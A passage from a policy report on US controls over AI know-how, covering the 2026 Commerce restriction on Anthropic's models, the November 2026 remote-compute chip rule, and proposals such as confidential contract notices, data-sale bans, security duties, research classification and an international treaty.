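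The two sides settled on a list of "trusted partners". On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to these partners and their foreign staff, or to its own foreign staff. Anthropic said the partners were American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. This second letter did not mention Fable 5, but by mid-July Anthropic had also regained permission to offer that model widely. Because the restriction ended so quickly, the courts may never decide whether it was lawful.

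For those weeks, the government could see unusually clearly who could use an advanced model and on what terms. But it learned nothing about Anthropic's dealings with the data vendors, contractors and research partners with whom the company exchanges most of its know-how. Reddie also points out that controls on use turn companies into gatekeepers that must watch their customers and guess their intentions on the government's behalf. A developer is better placed than an official to notice a suspicious request, but it has a commercial reason to keep the customer.

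### Renting chips from abroad

The rule that removed 4E091 in November also closed a gap in the controls on AI chips. American law already required a licence to ship advanced chips to a Chinese company, but the company could rent the same chips in a data centre in Malaysia because BIS had said in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power was not an export. BIS (2026) announced the rule in mid-November and, unusually, stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it.

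The Bureau of Industry and Security avoided the legal trouble of the June letter by attaching the control to the chips. Anyone who ships advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide a significant amount of computing power to a company from an arms-embargoed country or Macau. More than 20 countries are under such an embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea. If a data centre takes on such a customer after the chips are in place, the change of use counts as a new transfer, and the operator needs the licence. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities (2026)*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley, concludes that the rule narrows the earlier opinions without entirely overturning them.

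"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the limit is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

If those chips ran at 40% of their peak speed, they would perform about 3 × 10^17 operations a second. A training run of 10^26 operations would take them more than ten years, but a run the size of DeepSeek's V3 would take about four months. The limit therefore rules out training the largest models, but a patient developer could still train a useful one within it.

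Data centres that share their workload over a network count as one, according to Morrison Foerster, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by dividing a customer's chips between linked buildings. A customer could still try to rent smaller amounts from unconnected companies. Training one model across those companies' chips would be slow and awkward, but the customer could run many copies of a finished model without that difficulty.

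The ownership test depends on where a customer, or its ultimate parent company, has its headquarters. Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore therefore counts as Chinese, but a start-up that moves its headquarters out of China, as Manus did in 2025, might not. The Bureau of Industry and Security also expects data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. This could be difficult when a customer is owned through several layers of offshore funds. An operator who avoids asking can still break the rule, because "knowledge" in American export law includes being aware that something is very probable.

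There is an exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses what to show people in online shops and on social media. Similar chips can run a recommender one day and train a language model the next, so an operator relying on the exception would need to know what its customer is doing. Data centres do not normally learn that much about the work on their machines, and many honest customers would not want them to.

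The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips and related software and technology to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of smuggling. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files reports.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | The rule takes effect |
| 1 December 2026 | Monthly reporting begins for chips sent to American companies in the five countries |
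| 19 January 2027 | Public comments close |
| 17 February 2027 | Data centres that already served customers from arms-embargoed countries above the limit must have a licence or face future export restrictions |

The public can comment only after the rule has taken effect. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, explains that Commerce skipped the usual notice and comments by using a procedure that agencies often reserve for emergencies. Commerce had a clear reason to do so, since a long consultation would have given Chinese customers time to sign up for as much capacity as they could.

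It is also uncertain whether the government will enforce the rule. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, an analysis from December 2026, cites press reports that Commerce had paused its investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of supplying American computing power to Chinese customers, after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. Commerce did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List until 23 November, after the matter had become public. Officials apparently knew about the suspected transfers for months before they acted.

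Rhodium Group estimates that the United States' lead over China in computing power would double in 2027, from six times to twelve, if it firmly closed off remote access and smuggling and also withdrew licences for one of Nvidia's better chips. Under a more accommodating policy, the lead would fall to between three and five times by 2030. Rhodium considers a muddled course between the two most likely. Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that tighter controls would only push China to make its own chips faster, and Rhodium's figures partly support him. Even with firm enforcement, the estimated American lead in 2030 ranges from five to 17 times, depending mostly on how well China's chipmaking progresses.

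The November rule is the furthest the United States has gone in bringing private AI service contracts under government control. An operator in Malaysia now has to check who owns its customer, measure how much computing power it sells that customer, and apply for a US licence above a fixed amount. These requirements apply to computing power, not to advice. A Chinese developer that needs a licence to rent 800 chips in Johor can hire an American consultant to explain how to use the chips it already has, and normally neither of them has to report this to anyone.

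### What the rules now cover

With 4E091 gone, the general export rules apply to unpublished weights and training methods, to the extent that these count as technology or software. They require a licence for almost anything an exporter sends to a heavily sanctioned country such as Iran, to most companies on the Entity List, or to someone it knows will use it for weapons of mass destruction. A related rule forbids Americans to support such weapons programmes, or certain foreign military intelligence services, without a licence, even if the support consists only of services such as consulting or teaching. It is one of the few American rules in this area aimed directly at malevolent users.

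All these general limits depend on what the American party knows about its customer. They would not have stopped SCOPE if its managers really believed the story about oil and gas. A front company that gives a plausible purpose and is not on any list can therefore still buy AI know-how without an official seeing the contract.

In the table, "gap" means that no rule normally lets officials see the deal before the know-how is transferred. "General limits" means the rules on sanctioned countries, listed companies and forbidden uses.

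| AI know-how or service | Main federal rules in December 2026 | Do officials see the deal first? |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished model weights | General limits, since the removal of 4E091 | Gap |
| Published model weights | Outside the export rules | Gap, by design |
| Training code and recipes | General limits | Gap |
| Teaching and consulting by engineers | General limits, including the ban on supporting weapons programmes | Gap |
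| RL environments and experts' scoring guides | General limits | Gap |
| Tests of a model's dangerous abilities | General limits | Gap |
| Large datasets of Americans' sensitive personal data | Justice Department bans, restrictions and resale clauses | Usually not, but sellers must report suspected illegal resale |
| Use of a model through an API | Mostly the provider's own terms, since the June letter's restrictions ended | Gap |
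| Joint venture with, or investment in, a Chinese AI developer | Treasury rules on outbound investment | Not necessarily; the larger deals are banned and others need notice up to 30 days after closing |
| Foreign minority stake with access to technical information | CFIUS review | Sometimes |
| Licence combined with hiring the licensor's staff, between American companies | No security review | Gap |
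| Know-how for making advanced AI chips | Export controls on listed technology | Yes, where the destination requires a licence |
| Computing power rented to companies from arms-embargoed countries | The November 2026 rule | Yes, above the limit, through the licence application |

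## Proposals for oversight of AI know-how and their costs

For most kinds of AI know-how, no American rule requires companies to tell the government about their contracts, so officials may never learn of a contract they would want to question. The mildest remedy is to require companies to report certain contracts confidentially, without making them wait for permission to proceed.

### Confidential notice

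China began requiring something like this in October 2026. The nearest American proposal, in the America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar*, concerns models instead of contracts. The institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, notes that an executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary government testing only for models that a developer plans to release. Meanwhile, the developers' own staff use models about two months ahead of the public ones. One of the institute's three options is for leading developers to report regularly, perhaps monthly, on what their best unreleased models can do. The reports would go to the National Security Agency, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre.

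Developers could also notify the same offices of know-how contracts. In a hypothetical example, an American developer finds a way to choose training tasks that produces an equally good model with 40% less computing power. It licenses the method to a telecoms company in an allied country and sends two engineers to teach it for three months. The developer files a notice 30 days before the engineers travel.

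| Item in the notice | What the developer writes | What officials can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | The telecoms company and its main owners | Compare the names with intelligence and sanctions lists |
| Know-how | A training method, its code and three months of teaching | See that tacit knowledge is moving, as well as files |
| Effect | The same model for 40% less computing power | Judge what the partner could now build |
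| Other holders | A data centre in a third country and a contractor that prepares tasks | Ask about companies with which the developer has no contract |
| Safeguards | Limits on onward transfer, and how the developer would notice a breach | Suggest access logs or a narrower licence |
| Later events | A promise to report suspected leaks and new subcontractors | Learn of breaches that the parties might settle quietly |

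The notice should leave out how the method works, because officials need to know only what it does. They would not need a new power to block deals, because the Commerce Department could use the kind of letter it sent Anthropic in June.

The notice would still miss a lot. The engineers may explain more than the licence covers while helping to fix the customer's failing model. One of the partner's employees may take the know-how to another company a year later. If the partner lies about its owners, the developer will unknowingly repeat the lie. Two companies that wanted to avoid the notice could also arrange for the engineers to change employers, as Nvidia and Groq did, so the duty to notify would have to cover licences combined with staff moves.

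IBM's 2018 complaint that routine deals would overwhelm officials applies here too. If officials spent four hours on each notice and another 80 hours on one in twenty, 500 notices a year would take 4,000 hours, or about two full-time officials, and 50,000 would take 400,000 hours, or more than 200 officials. BIS could hardly manage the larger number. In July 2026, senators wrote to it about its staffing and slow enforcement, citing press reports of dysfunction and low morale (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

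The duty to notify should be narrow. It could cover unpublished weights and training methods from the largest developers, environments and tests that involve hacking or dangerous biology, and contracts to teach any of these. Ordinary API customers would be exempt. This would miss a brilliant idea at a small start-up, but a longer list would produce too many notices for anyone to read.

A weapons programme will not file a notice, but an honest supplier that it has deceived would.

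### Stopping sales of training data

Some people want to ban certain sales outright. Dagher would extend the Justice Department's rule on bulk personal data to made-to-order training material, rather than use export licences. The president would declare the supply of AI development services to countries such as China a national emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The Justice Department would then list the restricted services and the Chinese developers that nobody could sell them to. Vendors would have to find out who owned any other customer and what the data would train.

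Officials would not see each sale in advance, so they would depend on vendors' checks and on informers. Dagher expects informers to be useful. An existing programme pays people who report violations of the emergency powers law between 10% and 30% of the penalties, and the leading vendors each employ tens of thousands of contractors, any of whom might notice a forbidden project. By one count, four American companies have more than 75% of the market, and they have only a handful of large customers to check. According to a Just Security article, export rules suit discrete transfers between known parties but are a poor fit for an AI model that answers anonymous users worldwide. The sale of an RL environment is much closer to the kind of transfer that legislators wrote those rules for.

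An export licence requirement would instead let BIS see each proposed sale, so it could approve exercises in medical billing while refusing exercises in hacking. BIS already warns in its guidance that Americans may need authorisation to perform a contract that could help train AI models for companies headquartered in China. But the guidance builds on older rules about weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence, so a vendor of accounting exercises would probably conclude that it needs no licence.

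Dagher's plan is legally vulnerable because Congress has barred presidents from using the emergency powers law to regulate "informational materials". In 2020, federal judges relied partly on that exception to block President Trump's restrictions on TikTok. Dagher would get around it by regulating the service of building data to a customer's order and exempting anything offered to the general public. This might well succeed in court, but a vendor could then avoid the rule by refusing orders from Alibaba and offering a standard package to everyone.

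Chinese developers could also make the material themselves or buy it in China. Dagher replies that this would use up scarce computing power and skilled labour, and that nobody proposes to legalise chip exports just because smugglers exist. He is probably right that a ban would raise their costs, but it is less certain for how long, given how quickly investors are funding Chinese data vendors.

Representative Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, favours a simpler rule, that companies that want US government work should not help "a Pentagon-designated Chinese military company build better AI" (quoted in King 2026, *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI*, New York Post). Bidders would presumably have to declare their Chinese clients, but officials would learn nothing about the clients of vendors that never bid.

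This addresses a reasonable concern that a firm working closely with both the American and Chinese governments may have divided loyalties. American companies are deeply involved in China's economy, as the Council on Foreign Relations notes in its work on federal contracting. In 2023 Congress passed a similar restriction for the Pentagon's consultants, although it lets them keep both clients if they have an approved plan for managing the conflict of interest.

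A vendor forced to choose between Chinese customers and US government contracts will drop whichever is worth less. 观察者网's *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* (2026), a Chinese account of the Post's story, notes that Surge's contracts with the US Army and Air Force were small. Mercor, which earns little in China, might give up that business in the hope of larger government contracts. AfterQuery reportedly has more to lose in China and would more likely turn down government work. The Pentagon would then lose a supplier while the sales to China continued. People's Daily Online's *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety in AI* (2026) treats the demand as evidence of American insecurity, which is irrelevant if the demand would not work.

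### Security duties on developers and suppliers

Know-how shared under a lawful contract with a respectable partner can still leak through bad security. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that the US government should treat the security of the leading AI developers as a national responsibility and not leave it to private business judgement. Legislators could require any company that holds sensitive AI know-how to give access only to people who need it, keep logs, admit outside auditors and hold its subcontractors to the same terms. They could also protect employees who report breaches. The state would learn about weak security from the audits and about leaks from incident reports.

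The duties would also have to cover data suppliers, because they learn so much about their customers' models, as the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) points out. The Pentagon already passes duties down its supply chain. A contractor that handles sensitive unclassified information must report a hack within 72 hours and require its subcontractors to do the same.

A California law in force since January 2026 goes part of the way. It requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks, disclose their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, according to Business Law Today's *Show Me Your System Cards*. Large developers must also explain in their frameworks how they protect unreleased weights. But the theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, so a developer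 whose weights had just reached a hostile buyer might have nothing to report until someone was hurt. The law also protects employees responsible for these risks if they speak up, but it does not protect a data vendor's contractors.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. The European Union's AI Act is stronger on security, requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to adequately protect the models and the computers that hold them against cyberattack. The EU's AI Office can demand technical documents, including a description of the training data, and a voluntary code includes safeguards against theft by insiders as well as outsiders. None of the three laws requires developers to report whom they license their methods to, and none directly covers a vendor that trains no large model of its own.

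Most vendors of RL environments are tiny and have good reason to object, because an annual audit that Mercor could easily afford could cost one of them as much as an engineer's salary. Legislators could set stricter duties for more dangerous material, or let small vendors work inside their customers' secure systems. Working inside a customer's systems would keep the files safe but make the vendor more dependent on one large customer.

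Security duties also do not prevent transfers that the owner wants to make, so a company with impeccable security can still license its know-how to the wrong buyer.

### Secrecy orders and classified research

A government could instead try to make the knowledge secret. The United States keeps about 6,000 secrecy orders in force on patent applications. In *AI Policy Levers*, a review of the American government's existing powers, Fischer, Leung and colleagues (2021) expected such orders to play only a small part in AI, because they apply only to patent applications and AI researchers post new results online almost immediately. The leading developers have become more secretive since then, but they rely on trade secrets, and fear of a secrecy order would give them another reason not to apply for patents.

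The Atomic Energy Act goes much further, making information about how to build nuclear weapons secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out at home. Lawyers call this the "born secret" doctrine. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, see the Act as a reasonable precedent for classifying AI research. They also recount how secrecy succeeded in 1940, when American-based physicists, encouraged by Leo Szilard, withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German physicists got the same measurement wrong, relied on heavy water instead, and never obtained enough of it. It is hard to say how far this set back the German programme. The secret was also a single result known to a few people who agreed to keep it, whereas AI methods seldom stay within such a group for long.

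Mark and Scher think the First Amendment would be the main obstacle to classifying AI research. American courts presume that a prior restraint, an order that forbids speech or publication before it happens, is unconstitutional. To justify such an order for AI research, the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. That would be hard to show for a paper on more efficient training, because the paper's dangers depend on what many other people later do with it.

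The best-known case about software left the law unsettled. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged a rule that required him to get an arms export licence before publishing an encryption program. A district court ruled in 1996 that his source code was protected speech. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final decision. From this and later cases, Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not model weights. If they are right, Congress could restrict the release of weights much more easily than the publication of the methods behind them.

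Even nuclear secrecy has been hard to enforce. In 1979 a judge stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper published similar information.

Private contracts are easier to regulate than publications. Cremean (2025) argues that courts will generally uphold the government's decisions on export controls. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving training or expert advice to listed terrorist groups, even on peaceful subjects. A law against teaching AI methods to named dangerous recipients would therefore be more likely to survive a court challenge than one meant to keep the methods from everyone.

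There seems to be room for such a law. According to an August 2026 letter from the Office of Senator Ron Wyden, American companies can still legally provide support services to military, security and intelligence bodies in China. Existing rules forbid some help to military intelligence services, but that is a narrower group. A recipient could evade a list by creating a front company, so officials would need good intelligence to keep the list up to date.

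### An agreement between countries

American rules would not stop a developer in another country from sharing the same methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to restrict dangerous AI research everywhere. The treaty is mainly meant to prevent AI that people cannot control, but it would also stop companies from sharing the forbidden research under contract. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, require approval for runs above 10^22, and make research towards superintelligence illegal. Anyone with more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them at a monitored site.

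Checking what people are researching is harder than counting chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites a finding that about half of the new methods in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than the equivalent of eight H100 chips to develop, which is half the number the draft treaty would let anyone keep without monitoring. Inspectors would have a better chance of detecting research when ideas were tested at full scale, because large experiments need many more chips. Researchers have reason to run such tests, since some methods that look good in small experiments fail in large ones.

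Many of the 28 checks in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* concern people, since perhaps only tens of thousands of researchers can advance the field. Governments could interview them, station inspectors at the main developers, and require several employees from different divisions to sign statements that no one is doing forbidden work. They could also pay informers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does; it has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010. The paper's informal guess is that making the research a crime would cut the total effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. A hostile government could supply much of the remaining effort.

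Past agreements give mixed grounds for hope. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections, and then secretly employed tens of thousands of people to develop biological weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, but no member has ever done so.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would give up useful AI abilities and the American lead, and that inspectors might leak sensitive information. They accept these drawbacks because they think the alternative carries something like a 10% chance of human extinction, or worse. A reader who accepts that figure would find almost any workable agreement worth trying, but one who thinks the main danger is a criminal gang with a stolen method would want a remedy that sacrifices much less.

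### Which recipients each option would stop

The proposals differ greatly in how well they would stop three kinds of recipient: careless ones, who lose know-how through poor security; commercial ones, who want to sell better products; and malevolent ones.

| Option | Careless | Commercial | Malevolent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential notice | Often, if officials ask for safeguards | Only if officials decide to intervene | Sometimes, if the supplier is honest and an intelligence agency recognises the buyer |
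| Ban on data sales to listed developers | Hardly | Yes, until they find substitutes | Hardly, if a front company can buy or a trained model is public |
| Choice between US government work and Chinese clients | No | Some, depending on which work pays better | No |
| Security duties | Yes | No | Stops many thieves, but not an accepted customer |
| Classified research | Yes, by keeping know-how from most firms | Yes | Only while few people know the secret |
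| Ban on teaching named recipients | No | Only if listed | Yes, if officials have identified them |
| International agreement | Partly | Yes, where members enforce it | Large projects more easily than small ones |

Dagher's and McCaul's proposals, which have received the most political attention, mainly affect commercial recipients. They might be good policy for a country that wants to stay ahead of China, but they would do little to stop someone who wants to build a weapon. Notice is more useful against that person, but only if an official connects a name on a form with a piece of intelligence. None of the options recovers know-how that is already public. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still do some good after a developer publishes a model's weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

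### What control costs

The June 2026 order to Anthropic shows how much damage a broad rule can do in a short time. Rasser (2026) recalls in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the resulting worldwide shutdown lasted 18 days. Woodward and Rogoyski note that allied users had no warning and no remedy under their contracts. The Chinese competitor Z.ai took advantage at once, releasing its GLM-5.2 model the next day and advertising it as free of borders, Lawfare reports.

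Unpublished rules can also harm allies. In October 2026 the Trump administration had still not published its new framework for AI models, and Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear which models the framework covered and whether it prevented developers from sharing them with other governments. This matters for safety research because allied testing institutes need early access to find a model's dangerous abilities. However, Thurnherr (2025) warns in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that detailed test methods can also help malicious users. A notice system could let safety research go ahead and let officials ask questions afterwards, whereas a licence requirement would delay it.

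Controls based on nationality are especially disruptive in AI. The America First Policy Institute says that more than half the researchers at top American AI companies are foreign nationals, and treats this as a serious insider threat. But by that figure, a strict citizenship rule would stop most of these researchers from doing their jobs. A former Biden administration official told ChinaTalk that the administration had generally exempted emerging technologies from the deemed export rule because of the harm to American business.

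Suspicion of experts can also send their know-how abroad. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, lost his American security clearance in 1950 and spent five years under restrictions. He left for China in 1955 and led its missile development. His case is extreme, since few engineers are that important, but stolen documents could not have given China as much tacit knowledge as he did.

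Another common objection is that controls push rivals to become self-sufficient. Chan told a House committee that China was aggressively pursuing self-sufficiency in chips in the face of American controls, and that its developers had learned to get better results from limited computing power. Borman, a former BIS official quoted by Export Compliance Daily (2025), saw some validity in this argument and in the related one that lost sales leave American companies with less money for research, but he concluded only that controls needed careful calibration. China wanted its own chip industry long before the recent controls, so they can have caused only part of its effort. The objection may be stronger for training data, because starting a data company takes far less time and money than building a chip factory.

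Large companies can afford licences, lawyers and audits much more easily than small ones. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that a ban on distillation would artificially protect two or three leading developers and disadvantage everyone else who adapts their advances. Officials run a similar risk whenever they write rules with the help of the companies they regulate. The largest developers could probably cope with any of the options above, and might not mind if their smaller competitors could not.

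Finally, a government that collects secrets has to protect them. In 2015 the American government discovered that hackers had stolen personnel records covering about 22 million people from the Office of Personnel Management. Lohn (2026) mentioned the theft in testimony to a congressional commission on China, and said that China also buys compiled data from data vendors. Thurnherr adds that companies that lose confidence in a government institute may stop voluntarily sharing information with it.

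A thief who obtained a register of AI contracts could learn who holds valuable know-how, who teaches it and which subcontractor is the easiest to attack, even if the register left out the methods themselves. Officials could store the notices on computers with no outside connection and let very few people search them. They could also delete old notices, but some leaks are discovered only many years later, and investigators would then want the notices to find out who had held the know-how.
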